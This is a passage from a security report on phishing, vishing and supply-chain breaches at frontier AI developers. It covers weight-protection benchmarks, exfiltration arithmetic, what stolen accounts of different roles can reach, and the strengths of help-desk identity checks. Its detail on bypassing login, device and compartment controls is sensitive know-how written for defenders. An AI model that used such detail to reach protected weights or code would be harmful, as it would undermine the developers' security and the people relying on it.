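Google has confirmed the clearest case of vishing against a frontier AI developer. On 4 June 2025 it published *The Cost of a Call*, Google Threat Intelligence Group's analysis of UNC6040, the group behind the Salesforce thefts. In August it added that similar activity by the group had reached one of Google's own Salesforce databases in June.

The database held contact information and notes on small and medium businesses. The intruders copied business names and contact details before Google cut off their access. Google said most of this information was already public, but did not describe the call or the employee involved. If the attack followed the group's usual pattern, it succeeded because an employee was allowed to connect an outside application.

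The Salesforce system that UNC6040 breached at Google was far removed from the company's AI models. At other victims, though, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw UNC6040 use stolen logins to move from Salesforce to Okta and Microsoft 365. Google has not reported any such movement in its own breach. Its own researchers were tracking UNC6040 when it got in, so expertise in one part of a company does not necessarily protect the rest.

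### OpenAI: a forum, a phishing campaign and a supplier

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The New York Times made the breach public in July 2024, in a report that The Star reprinted as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The reporter's two unnamed sources said the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI.

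The report does not explain how the hacker got in, so this may not have been social engineering. But it is the closest known case to a theft of algorithmic insights from a frontier AI developer, and the hacker did not need access to the training systems. The intruders at Electronic Arts also started from the company's internal chat.

OpenAI's executives told staff about the breach in April 2023 but did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a technical program manager at OpenAI, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to keep China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI disagreed with many of his claims about its work.

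A year after the forum breach, a suspected Chinese group targeted OpenAI's staff. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) describes emails in which the group posed as a ChatGPT user who needed support. An attached file would have shown the employee a list of error messages while it installed software that gave the group control of the computer. OpenAI received a tip in May 2024 and found that its email security had blocked the messages before they reached employees' work inboxes.

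The group had also written to employees' personal addresses, and OpenAI did not say whether those messages arrived. LAPSUS$ had used personal accounts to recover work accounts, so access to them matters. SweetSpecter's attacker posed as a customer, unlike in both kinds of impersonation described so far. Staff who answer customers have to open messages from strangers, so a rule to deal only with known colleagues would not help them.

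In November 2025 intruders reached data on OpenAI's customers through Mixpanel, a company that analyzed traffic on OpenAI's website for software developers. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Mixpanel traced the breach to a phishing text message. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the exported data could include customers' names, email addresses, approximate locations and account IDs, but did not include passwords, API keys or chats. In December OpenAI clarified that the breach also affected some ChatGPT users, including people who had submitted help center tickets.

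OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and warned customers that criminals could use the data for phishing. Knowing a customer's name, email address and account ID would help a criminal pose convincingly as OpenAI's support staff to that customer, or as the customer to OpenAI.

### Contractors and poisoned software, 2026

The best-documented intrusions at AI developers in 2026 did not depend on deceiving an employee. Several started with malicious code that attackers had hidden in widely used free software packages. Computers at the AI developers and their suppliers downloaded the code automatically.

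Mercor is a startup that recruits experts to produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. It confirmed a breach linked to a poisoned version of LiteLLM, a package for connecting applications to AI services, according to Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026). A gang using the Lapsus$ name claimed to have taken up to four terabytes, including source code, and published samples that appeared to include Slack data and internal ticketing information. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Reports that the thieves got customers' datasets or details of secret AI projects were unconfirmed in April.

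The Mercor data seems to have helped with another intrusion within weeks. Anthropic had released its Claude Mythos Preview model to only about 40 companies because it was good at finding security flaws. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) recounts Bloomberg's report that a few members of a private chat group began using the model on the day Anthropic announced it. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's online location from what the Mercor leak had revealed about Anthropic's habits.

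Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access to Claude Mythos through a vendor's environment. A spokesperson said the access had not affected Anthropic's own systems, according to SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos*. The group involved could send requests to the model but did not get its weights, so Anthropic could still cut the group off. The limit on what a contractor could access reportedly failed.

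Leaks like Mercor's could also help someone impersonate an employee to a help desk. A caller who has read a company's internal tickets knows how its staff word requests and which projects they would plausibly mention.

OpenAI had two incidents with compromised software packages that spring. In March, an automated process for signing its Mac apps ran a malicious version of the Axios package. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) acknowledges that the process was set to accept new versions without a waiting period. OpenAI thought the attackers probably had not obtained the signing certificate, which proves that an app comes from the company, but replaced it anyway.

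In May, malware from another package infected two OpenAI employees' computers. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware took a limited set of credentials from internal code repositories that the two employees could open. Those repositories also contained signing certificates for OpenAI's apps on several operating systems. OpenAI was introducing settings that would have blocked the package, but they had not yet reached the two computers. The company found no evidence that the attackers took intellectual property. An intruder who took over the same two employees' accounts by tricking the help desk into a reset might have been able to open the same repositories.

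The May attack also reached Mistral AI, a French developer. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that TeamPCP, the group blamed for the LiteLLM attack, offered about 450 of Mistral's code repositories for roughly $25,000. The files covered training, fine-tuning and model delivery. Mistral confirmed that the attack had contaminated some of its published software but said its core systems were unaffected. TechNadu's *TeamPCP Claims Mistral AI Breach* (2026) quotes Mistral's finding that a developer's device was involved.

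CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI in September with the help of a Claude model. No case of social engineering against xAI or the leading Chinese developers has been publicly confirmed, which may reflect limited disclosure as much as good defenses.

### Who would try, and what they would want

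Extortion groups account for most publicly reported help desk attacks. They want data that the victim will pay to keep private or that someone else will buy. Extortionists called or emailed UNC6040's victims, sometimes months after the intrusion, and demanded bitcoin within 72 hours. LAPSUS$ was less predictable and sometimes published stolen data without asking for money.

The prices suggest that extortion pays better than selling stolen data. TeamPCP asked $25,000 for Mistral's code, while Caesars paid $15 million for a promise to delete its customer database. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, which may have lowered what a buyer would pay for its code. Still, few criminals know anyone who could use a frontier model's training code, and the developer they stole it from has a strong reason to pay. Extortionists who got a developer's weights would probably threaten to publish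 them.

A state would value the same files for its own use. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that the incentive to steal weights grows as models become more powerful and more expensive to build. SweetSpecter's emails are the best public evidence that a group with apparent ties to China has tried to get inside a US AI company. The emails don't show what the group was after, and its earlier known targets were political bodies in the Middle East, Africa and Asia. Fiegerman (2024) reports in *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees* that the attempt renewed concern about Chinese theft of AI secrets.

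States have less reason than criminals to use a help desk call. They gain most if the developer never notices the breach, and a login reset is easy to notice. The employee may find that her login has stopped working, and the help desk may have a recording of the caller. An extortionist who plans to announce the theft within days can accept that risk, but so could a state in a hurry, and a state could also pay criminals to make the call. No public case at an AI developer shows a state doing this.

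Some intruders seem to want neither money nor secrets for a government, which makes their motives harder to predict. OpenAI believed its 2023 hacker was a private individual. The people who used Mythos, a model that Anthropic had tried to restrict, were motivated only by curiosity and reportedly did not use it for cyberattacks.

### What the silence is worth

The public learned of these incidents in different ways, and often late.

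| Incident | Deception of staff | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2022 | Possible | The attackers announced it |
| Nvidia, 2022 | Possible | Nvidia confirmed some of the attackers' claims |
| OpenAI forum, 2023 | Unknown | Unnamed sources told the press, more than a year later |
| OpenAI phishing, 2024 | Attempted; email security blocked it | OpenAI published it about five months after the tip |
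| Google, 2025 | Yes, by phone | Google published it about two months later |
| Mixpanel, 2025 | Yes, by text message, at a supplier | OpenAI published it 17 days after Mixpanel noticed |
| Mercor, 2026 | None known | Mercor confirmed it |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | None known | Bloomberg reported it |
| Mistral AI, 2026 | None known | The attackers advertised the files and Mistral confirmed an attack |

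The theft of technical discussions from OpenAI took the longest to become public. US breach notification laws mainly protect personal data, so Caesars had to tell state officials about its stolen customer database, while OpenAI could choose whether to disclose the theft of its research. A developer could therefore lose the research or model weights that make it an attractive target without having to notify customers. It might not even know that its weights had been stolen, because copying them leaves the originals in place.

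The lack of reports is still some evidence, and a rough calculation shows how much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone starts with a 20% belief that an impostor has at some point got from a help desk reset to a developer's weights. Suppose they also think such a theft would have become public half the time. Having heard nothing, they should lower their estimate to

$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.50}{0.20 \times 0.50 + 0.80} \approx 0.11.$$

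If one such theft in ten would have become public, the estimate falls only from 20% to about 18%. The first assumption is more reasonable for extortion groups, which have to contact their victim and often publish what they took. The second is closer for a state that wants to stay hidden. The record is therefore fairly good evidence that no extortion group has taken a frontier model's weights this way, but poor evidence about whether a state has.

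The public record is weaker still on smaller failures. If an AI developer spotted an impostor within minutes, as Co-op did, and stopped them before they took any customer data, it would have little reason to tell anyone that its help desk had granted the reset.

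## How far is a stolen employee account from the model weights?

A help desk reset gives an intruder one employee's login. How far the intruder can get with it at a frontier AI developer depends on whose login it is, what the intruder wants and what the company checks after sign-in. The weights can be very hard to reach from an ordinary account, but the methods used to build them are usually much easier to reach.

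### RAND's yardstick

Developers and policymakers usually discuss weight security using terms from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND. It lists 38 attack vectors (ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights) in nine categories. The vectors range from unpatched software to bribery and military takeover. The report groups social engineering under compromising existing credentials, along with guessing passwords, finding exposed ones and using a first foothold to gain more access.

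RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the attacker class with the same number. The last column of the table below gives RAND's estimate of how often social engineering would succeed.

| Attacker class | One operation, at most | Level meant to stop it | Social engineering succeeds |
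|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | SL1 | 40–60% |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | SL2 | 60–80% |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million | SL3 | Over 80% |
| OC4, leading state-sponsored groups | 100 people, a year, $10 million | SL4 | Over 80% |
| OC5, top priorities of the strongest states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | SL5 | Over 80% |

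RAND puts insiders in OC3 with crime syndicates, even though insiders have far less money and skill, because they start with access and cost about as much to defend against as a syndicate does. OC3 also covers well-known criminal hacker groups, so Scattered Spider probably belongs there when it works hard on one target. RAND would count it as OC2 when it makes quick attempts on many companies. SL3 is therefore the relevant level for most criminals who call help desks.

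### What the percentages mean

The percentages are expert judgments. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, asked them to score the vectors, and revised the scores through rounds of comments and workshops. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors. RAND describes the results as a rough average of opinion, though it found little disagreement about attacks on credentials or about the weaker attacker classes.

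The experts also counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if many steps remained. They imagined an average technology company at SL1, where employees typically log in with a password and a code from a text message or an app. So the table does not mean that an amateur has an even chance of stealing a frontier model.

In one respect the figures understate the danger, because each describes a single operation against a single company. If an amateur has a 50% chance each time and tries three similar companies, the chance of at least one success is

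$$1-(1-0.5)^3 = 0.875.$$

Getting in is also easier than getting further. RAND gives an amateur only a 20–40% chance of expanding illegitimate access, while a crime syndicate has a chance of over 80% at each step. In the 2022 Uber breach, one of RAND's examples, the attacker deceived an employee to get past an authentication app, then used the stolen login to reach the console of Uber's security software and run code on more computers.

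RAND's main defense against social engineering is the hardware security key, which it requires at SL2 for anything that touches the weights. Employees must use the key for each such action, or again once about a minute has passed since they last used it. This would stop callers who collect login codes, but not an impostor who has persuaded the help desk to enroll their own key.

### What stands between a login and the weights

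RAND's SL2 does not cover insider threats, which RAND calls one of the biggest remaining risks at that level. SL3 does cover them, and RAND notes that its insider measures also reduce the risk from outsiders who pose as insiders, a description that fits a successful help desk impostor.

The first barrier is usually a check on the device. At SL3, a company allows only devices that comply with its security rules onto its network, and it either bars personal phones and laptops or holds them to a similar policy. The ReliaQuest and Nvidia cases suggest that this stops an impostor only if registering a new device takes more than a login. It also fails if the intruder controls the employee's own laptop.

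The next is need-to-know access. SL2 limits the weights to relevant employees, but these can include an entire development team. SL3 sets numbers:

- at most 100 people may run their own code on the weights, with a limit on what comes out;
- at most 50 may work with them freely on an isolated network;
- at most 20 may make copies.

All of these permissions expire unless renewed. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about capping the number of people with access. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, and others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Caps help against help desk attacks because they reduce the employees worth impersonating from thousands to a short list that the company knows in advance.

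At SL3, two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve each new copy of the full weights. An intruder with one stolen login can only submit a request and hope that a colleague approves it without looking closely, but an intruder with two can approve their own request. RAND deals with this at SL4, where a change to the software that controls access to the weights must wait at least 24 hours. The delay gives other staff time to notice if someone using several employees' devices pushes a change through overnight.

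Separate administrator accounts protect the people who manage these systems. An administrator reads mail and chats with colleagues from an ordinary account and uses a second one only for administration. An intruder who gets the help desk to reset the ordinary account then gains no special rights. The separation does little if the help desk can also reset the second account, as it could at the Okta customers where callers got Super Administrators' MFA reset in 2023.

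Some powerful accounts don't look like administrators' accounts. Experts told RAND that even well-defended companies sometimes give people in operations or legal departments emergency access to sensitive material, such as all the relevant encryption keys. This access particularly worried RAND because it bypasses many other defenses and some of the people who hold it know little about technology.

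The last barrier limits how much data can leave. SL3 allows researchers to work with the weights without being able to read them directly. A company can offer only approved functions, such as one that takes in text and returns the model's answer. It can let researchers run any code on a server with a strict limit on output. Or it can give them full access in a room with no outside connections and no way to carry storage devices in or out.

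These arrangements slow research down. RAND acknowledged that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), give full access to the weights and satisfy none of the three. A developer that lets its researchers keep using such tools has not reached SL3, even if its logins are secure.

RAND's SL3 benchmark also includes a test of how far a stolen account reaches at a particular company. The company hires an elite outside team, gives its members real employee credentials and lets them try to get to the weights.

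### Copying a two-terabyte model

Frontier models are large enough that the speed of the connection matters. Suppose, with an invented figure in the range RAND gives, that a model's weights take up 2 terabytes. An intruder who can read the files and send them out at 1 gigabit per second, the speed of a good office connection, needs

$$\frac{2\times10^{12}\ \text{bytes}\times 8}{10^{9}\ \text{bits per second}} = 16{,}000\ \text{seconds} \approx 4.4\ \text{hours}.$$

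The copy could be complete before the real employee wakes up and finds that her login has stopped working. If the company limits everything leaving that system to 100 kilobytes per second, the same theft takes

$$\frac{2\times10^{12}}{10^{5}} = 2\times10^{7}\ \text{seconds} \approx 231\ \text{days}.$$

Few impostors could keep a stolen account for that long, because the employee would ask for her login back within a day or two.

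A thief may not need every byte, though. Models still work fairly well when each weight is stored in only 4 bits, and part of some models might be dangerous by itself. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the stored size, which is 200 gigabytes for the invented model. At 100 kilobytes per second, copying that out would take about 23 days instead of 231, though 23 days is still a long time to go unnoticed.

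In one RAND example, a server that returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour would need about 570 years to release 2 terabytes of weights. RAND also suggests allowing each approved researcher 1 gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 researchers. At that rate, an intruder with one stolen account would need 167 years to copy the full 2 terabytes, but one who controlled all 50 accounts could take a 200-gigabyte version in four months.

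RAND's other suggestion, a cap on total output of less than 1% of the weights' size per year, closes that gap. For this model the cap comes to 20 gigabytes a year, which 50 researchers using their full allowance would exceed in under two weeks. A company would therefore have to make the personal allowances much smaller to stay under the cap. Unlike the personal allowances, the total cap still holds if an intruder gets control of many accounts at once.

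Some of RAND's experts called limits on output incredibly useful and said they need not get in the way of legitimate work. Others thought the limits would be ineffective and would severely harm that work. For the weights, the arithmetic supports the first group's view, provided that every route out has a limit. RAND's SL3 limits output only for some ways of working with the weights. SL4 limits every connection and enforces this in hardware, for example with cables that cannot carry data any faster.

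Limits on outbound data do not protect training methods. A one-page description of a new technique is about 4 kilobytes, which would take 0.04 seconds to send at 100 kilobytes per second and 36 seconds at 400 kilobytes per hour. Any limit loose enough to let a researcher read her own results would also let that page out.

### Methods are easier to take than weights

RAND's 2024 framework left out methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the framework to methods, which it calls algorithmic insights. The researchers consulted 20 experts, most of them in security, through a workshop, worksheets and interviews.

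Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories, 38 from the earlier framework and six new. The new ones include former employees who remember methods, people who read a screen over someone's shoulder, and elicitation, in which someone steers a friendly conversation until an employee reveals more than they meant to. They note that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass on some insights. Workshop participants gave the example of the attention mechanism, the central idea behind today's language models, which could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

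An outsider can try to draw information out of employees at a conference, but a stolen account makes this easier. The intruder can message the employee's teammates on the company's chat and ask how a training run was set up. Teammates who would be careful with a stranger have little reason to suspect a message from a colleague's account.

The experts rated social engineering as feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. They gave the same rating to attacks through exposed credentials, badly configured systems and former employees. These attacks work mostly because defenders make mistakes. Getting an account is an early step in a long operation to steal weights, but it may be nearly the whole operation for an attacker who wants methods.

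Internal AI tools can give a stolen account access to even more. If a company gives a coding assistant access to its entire codebase, the assistant may include restricted code in its suggestions to employees who aren't allowed to open the original files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list this as an attack vector and report that security staff at frontier AI companies are increasingly concerned about it.

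Whether stolen methods are worth more than stolen weights depends on the thief. Anyone with suitable computers can run a stolen model at once. A method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to train models, but they can use it in every model they build. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language model performance about every eight months. At that pace, a rival two years behind that stole all the leader's methods could match the leader with about an eighth of the computing power it would otherwise need. This is an upper limit on the gain from theft, because researchers published many of the methods behind the trend.

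The central defense is compartmentalization, dividing the research so that no one person or account can see all of it. At the second of RAND's five security levels for protecting insights, this is an informal habit of sharing sensitive work only with the teams that need it. At the third, the company formally defines the compartments, enforces them through its login system and bans personal devices from AI research. RAND found that experts largely agreed about the first two levels, which are mostly good ordinary practice, but disagreed more about whether the higher levels were worthwhile.

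A company can choose different security levels for its weights and its methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a developer that aims for the fourth level for its weights and the second for its methods, because it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. An attacker who got in through that company's help desk would have almost no chance of getting the weights but a good chance of learning how the company built the model.

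### Three stolen accounts

The comparison below applies RAND's benchmarks to three employees' accounts, assuming the help desk has already enrolled the intruder's own security key. RAND does not compare accounts itself. The two levels for methods are the second and third of RAND's insight levels. The middle column relies more on inference because RAND's benchmarks cover theft of the weights, not misuse of the training clusters.

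| Stolen account | Weights | Training infrastructure | Algorithmic insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary employee, such as a recruiter | No access at SL2 or SL3 | No access | At level 2, whatever teams share widely; at level 3, only material outside the compartments |
| Researcher with cluster access | SL2: may be able to read and copy them, with logging; SL3: can use them only through restricted interfaces | Can run jobs and affect their own experiments at either level | At level 2, the team's code and documents; at level 3, the compartments they belong to |
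| Identity administrator | SL2: can probably give a controlled account a researcher's access; SL3: needs a second person and must pass a second layer of security | Can probably give a controlled account access to the clusters | Potentially every compartment that the login system enforces |

**The ordinary employee.** Even at SL2, a recruiter's account should not give an attacker access to the weights, but it would still give access to the company's chat, shared documents and staff directory. In 2023, an intruder at OpenAI learned about its technology through an internal forum alone. The directory and chat would also help an attacker make a more convincing help desk call posing as an employee with more access.

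Moving from SL2 to SL3 matters most for the weights when the stolen account belongs to a researcher. At SL2 the company records what the researcher does with the weights and looks for stray copies, but RAND does not require it to limit how fast data can leave. The log helps only if someone reads it within the 4.4 hours that the copy takes. At SL3 the same account can only ask the model questions or run approved code, so extracting the weights would take months or years.

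The researcher's access to the clusters changes much less between levels. She needs to start training jobs for her work, so an intruder with her account can start them too, use up expensive computing time or spoil an experiment. SL3 requires frequently comparing the software that protects the weights with a clean reference copy, which would reveal some tampering but not a bad setting in an experiment that the researcher was allowed to change.

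**The identity administrator.** This account has little direct access, but it can change what other accounts can access. At SL2, a single administrator could probably add an account to the group that may read the weights, or enroll a new security key for a researcher and log in as her. RAND treats changes to security settings as sensitive, so the administrator would need a security key and the system would record the change, but neither measure would stop an intruder who already has the administrator's key.

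SL3 makes this harder by requiring a second person's approval for sensitive changes and two independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. If the login system is one layer, the other has to keep working when an intruder controls the login system. A company that enforces two-person approval through the same identity provider doesn't meet that standard, because an intruder who can log in as any employee can also log in as the second approver. This is a realistic problem, since Okta has described how intruders impersonated employees through a second identity provider in 2023.

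Compartments have the same weakness at the third insight level, where the login system decides who belongs to each one, so whoever controls it may be able to join them all. The fourth level adds encryption between compartments and makes the operating system keep them apart, so that even a privileged user in one cannot read files in another. RAND expects measures at that level to change how a company works. A company can probably defend itself more cheaply against criminals who call help desks by making sure that no help desk agent can reset an identity administrator's login.

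### The Hacktron test of OpenAI

A security test provides the best recent public evidence of how far one employee's account can reach at a frontier AI developer. On 23 July 2026, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron began looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's public user forum. According to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026), they found a flaw connected to the forum's third-party software, got into an OpenAI employee's ChatGPT account and eventually reached the company's internal code on GitHub, a code-hosting service.

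The test shows what could follow if a help desk granted a reset to an impostor, but nobody called a help desk, and the test is no evidence that OpenAI's would grant one. Miranda (2026), in *Claude ayudó a hackear cuentas de ChatGPT de empleados de OpenAI*, reports that the researchers could take over accounts for both ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. Coding assistants need access to code to be useful, which may explain how a chatbot account led to a repository. If so, this is close to the danger that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues described in the same month.

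Trent (2026) argues in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did* that the more important failure was in OpenAI's single sign-on, although the Claude model that helped with the attack got most of the attention. Claude helped exploit a flaw in the forum software that already had a fix, but the forum was only a community site. According to Trent, the login system let the researchers use their access there to reach the company's private code. He is a commentator and was not a party to the test, but the reported sequence of events fits his argument.

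Trent calls the repository a monorepo, a single repository that holds many of a company's projects. Keeping code together makes engineers' work easier, but it also lets an intruder see a lot of code with one successful login. Need-to-know rules would help much only if they limited which parts of the repository each employee could see.

The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026) relays Hacktron's statement that its team reached an internal OpenAI code repository before reporting the flaws. OpenAI fixed them, cancelled the affected login sessions and paid the team $6,500. The reported access was to code and not to model weights, as one would expect from RAND's distinction between the two. But the researchers were looking for flaws to report, so where they stopped is not a reliable sign of how far a thief could have gone.

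The route also shows a weakness in device checks. A company may block unknown laptops from its internal systems but let employees use its public product from any device. If an employee's account on that product connects to internal code, an intruder may not need a company device. An impostor who persuaded a help desk to reset the same employee's login might have been able to take the same last steps without first finding a flaw in the forum.

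## Which ways of checking a caller's identity hold up?

An impostor's chance of getting as far as Hacktron's researchers did depends first on how the help desk checks who is calling. Anyone who asks for a reset has lost, or claims to have lost, the device that normally proves their identity, so the agent needs some other proof. An impostor can find or fake much of what help desks usually accept.

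The table lists eleven checks, roughly from weakest to strongest. The times are estimates.

| Check | What a pass proves | Do cloned voice or video weaken it? | Cost to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller ID | The call displayed a certain number | No, it is weak already | None |
| Personal questions | The caller knows facts about the employee | No, the facts are enough | A minute |
| Recognizing the voice | The caller sounds like the employee | Yes, badly | None |
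| Manager's confirmation | Someone who seems to be the manager agrees | Yes, if it happens by phone or video | The manager's time, and a wait across time zones |
| Callback to the number on file | Someone answers the employee's phone | Only if the agent relies on the voice | A few minutes; impossible if the phone is gone |
| Code sent to an enrolled device | Someone with the device passed on the code | A little, since a cloned colleague could ask for the code | Seconds; impossible if the device is gone |
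| Video call with an ID card | A face on screen resembles a photo on a card with the right name | Yes | About 20 minutes for a trained agent |
| Scanned document with a liveness check | Software judged the document genuine and the face live | Yes, if false video reaches the software | A few minutes and a fee |
| Saved recovery code | The person has a code issued earlier | No | Storing the code safely |
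| Appearance in person | A person on site matches the company's records | No | Travel |
| Second security key | The person holds a key enrolled earlier | No | The price of a key, and keeping it apart from the first |

### Facts, phone numbers and voices

Security questions failed at Co-op, at the companies LAPSUS$ attacked and at US health organizations. *Social Engineering Attacks Targeting IT Help Desks in the Health Sector* (2024), an alert from the US health department's cybersecurity center, HC3, describes callers who posed as finance staff and gave the real employee's staff ID number, the last four digits of their Social Security number and other personal details. The callers said their phone was broken, got the help desk to enroll a new one, and then diverted payments to their own bank accounts. HC3 thinks they had collected the answers from networking sites and earlier data breaches.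 Each stolen customer database, such as the one from Caesars, makes such questions easier to answer.

Google Cloud, whose security firm Mandiant investigated Scattered Spider's intrusions, noticed that the group's callers often asked the help desk agent to repeat a question and then paused for a long time, probably to look through notes. An agent could treat this as a warning sign, but people who have just lost their laptop also hesitate.

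NIST forbids using knowledge questions to verify identity at any level. Organizations may ask them only as an extra fraud check, where a wrong answer can raise suspicion. Google Cloud's advice to companies facing Scattered Spider is looser and lists challenge questions alongside video calls and ID checks. NIST's rule fits past attacks better, because callers have repeatedly had the answers ready.

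Caller ID is no better, because the network displays whatever number the caller's equipment or phone service supplies. The callers in the health sector used a local area code, and in NCC Group's tests the victim saw a familiar number.

Recognizing a caller's voice fails as a check because, as noted earlier, listeners accepted cloned voices almost as often as the real speaker's. NIST bars voice comparison for logins, but its volume on identity proofing (establishing that a person is who they claim to be) still lists voiceprints among the features that software may compare with official records. A help desk would be safer following the stricter rule.

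### Contacting the real employee or a manager

In a callback, the agent ends the call and dials the number in the employee's record. An impostor is not usually on that line, and the real employee learns that someone has asked for a reset. HC3 recommends callbacks but warns that the caller may claim to be too busy to take one. The check works only if the agent then refuses the reset, however senior the caller seems.

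SIM swapping also defeats a callback. NIST recommends asking the phone company whether a number has recently moved before relying on it. A more common problem is that many people who need a reset have lost the phone the agent would call. Impostors have exploited this by reporting a lost or broken phone, so a callback stops them only if the procedure is also strict with callers who can't receive one.

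A help desk can ask the caller's manager to confirm a request. Clorox's procedure relied on the manager's name and user ID, so it was another test of what the caller knew. Manager confirmation is useful only if the agent contacts the manager using details from the company directory, and even then a cloned voice could deceive the manager.

NIST describes a more careful version called a recovery contact. The employee names a trusted colleague in advance, and the system sends that colleague a code to pass on. An impostor would have to identify and deceive that colleague too. If the colleague hands over the code only in person or after questioning the caller about shared work, a cloned voice doesn't help much.

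A code sent to a device the employee has already enrolled is good evidence of a caller's identity unless someone has tricked the employee into sharing it. The callers Okta tracks as O-UNC-067 got codes by starting a real reset while on the phone with the employee. A company can avoid this weakness by accepting only a security key or passkey, which gives the employee nothing to read out. But an employee who still has a key or passkey can enroll a replacement without the help desk.

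### Faces and documents

On a video call, the agent can check the caller against an ID card, as Samuel Merritt University's technicians do. NIST accepts this method, but its requirements go far beyond what most help desks do. Staff must train on pictures of relatives, twins and lookalikes, pass a test every year, and have screens and connections good enough to show a document's details. They must also ask the caller to do something unpredictable, such as moving an object in front of their face, because fake video of a face tends to break down when something covers it.

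The alternative is to have software check the caller's identity. The employee photographs an ID card and takes a selfie, and the service checks that the card looks genuine, that the two faces match, and that a live person is in front of the camera. This last step, called a liveness check, is meant to catch someone holding up a photo or wearing a mask. Samsara, which sells sensors and software for vehicle fleets, uses such a service for its own staff. Under its instructions, an employee who has forgotten a password scans a code with a phone, completes the ID check and resets the password in Okta.

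NIST sets minimum accuracy figures for these services, and they show where the weak point is:

- the face comparison may match the wrong person at most once in 10,000 attempts, and reject the right person at most once in 100;
- the liveness check must let through fewer than 7% of attempts to fool it;
- the document check may accept up to 10% of fraudulent documents and reject up to 10% of genuine ones.

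Consider an impostor who presents a forged license with the employee's name and his own photo. His face matches the card and he is really there, so the face comparison and the liveness check both pass. Only the document check stands in his way, and a service that just met NIST's standard could let one such forgery in ten through. If he could try five different forgeries, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

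$$1-(1-0.1)^5\approx 0.41.$$

Limiting attempts is therefore important, as is comparing the live face with something the impostor did not supply, such as the photo the company took for the employee's badge. His own face then no longer helps him, and he has to produce a convincing live image of the employee's face.

In an injection attack, an intruder feeds forged video directly into the connection between the camera and the software or agent that checks it. NIST writes that all types of remote identity proofing are "in some way vulnerable" to such attacks and forged media. It requires services to look for signs of a virtual camera or a tampered phone, analyze every image for manipulation, and test their detectors against known forgeries. It adds that live capture and liveness checks make the attacks harder but don't stop all of them.

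Microsoft's planning guide for account recovery makes the stronger claim that an intruder who has taken over a user's devices still "cannot pass" the document and face checks. NIST's assessment is more believable, since NIST has no product to sell. Still, none of the help desk breaches described earlier involved a forged document or false video, and preparing both takes an impostor much more work than looking up a birth date.

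### Codes, spare keys and showing up

A saved recovery code is a random code that the company gives an employee at enrollment to print or write down and store safely. NIST requires at least 64 random bits, which allows about 18 billion billion possibilities, too many to guess. The system stores only a scrambled form of the code and replaces the code after each use. A paper code can go missing with a laptop bag, and an employee who saves the code in a shared drive puts it where Scattered Spider's members look for credentials. An attacker can also trick the employee into typing it on a fake page.

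IDPro, an association of identity professionals, gives the example of Reddit, where backup codes are the only fallback and a user who has lost the codes, the password and the login devices loses the account for good. An employer can't leave a researcher locked out forever, so backup codes can reduce the number of help desk calls but can't replace every other check.

A second security key avoids most of these problems because it is phishing-resistant. Using it proves that the caller holds a key the company linked to the account when her identity was not in doubt. Its main weakness is that people keep both keys in the same bag and can lose them together.

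Appearing in person is the hardest check for the criminals described so far to pass, because a caller in Britain cannot easily get to an office in California and would risk arrest there. HC3 reports that some hospitals require it for resets. Staff must still compare the visitor with a badge photo or another record, because some criminals will turn up. TechNadu's *UNC3753 Targeted US Law Firms in Vishing Extortion Campaign* reports that people possibly linked to an extortion group tried to get into offices in 2026, though they wanted to copy data onto USB drives rather than ask for resets.

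### What NIST requires at each level

NIST wrote its guidelines for US government services, but companies can use them as a benchmark. The guidelines grade identity proofing by identity assurance level (IAL) and logins by authentication assurance level (AAL).

| Level | Where the check happens | Evidence | Attacks it should limit |
|---|---|---|---|
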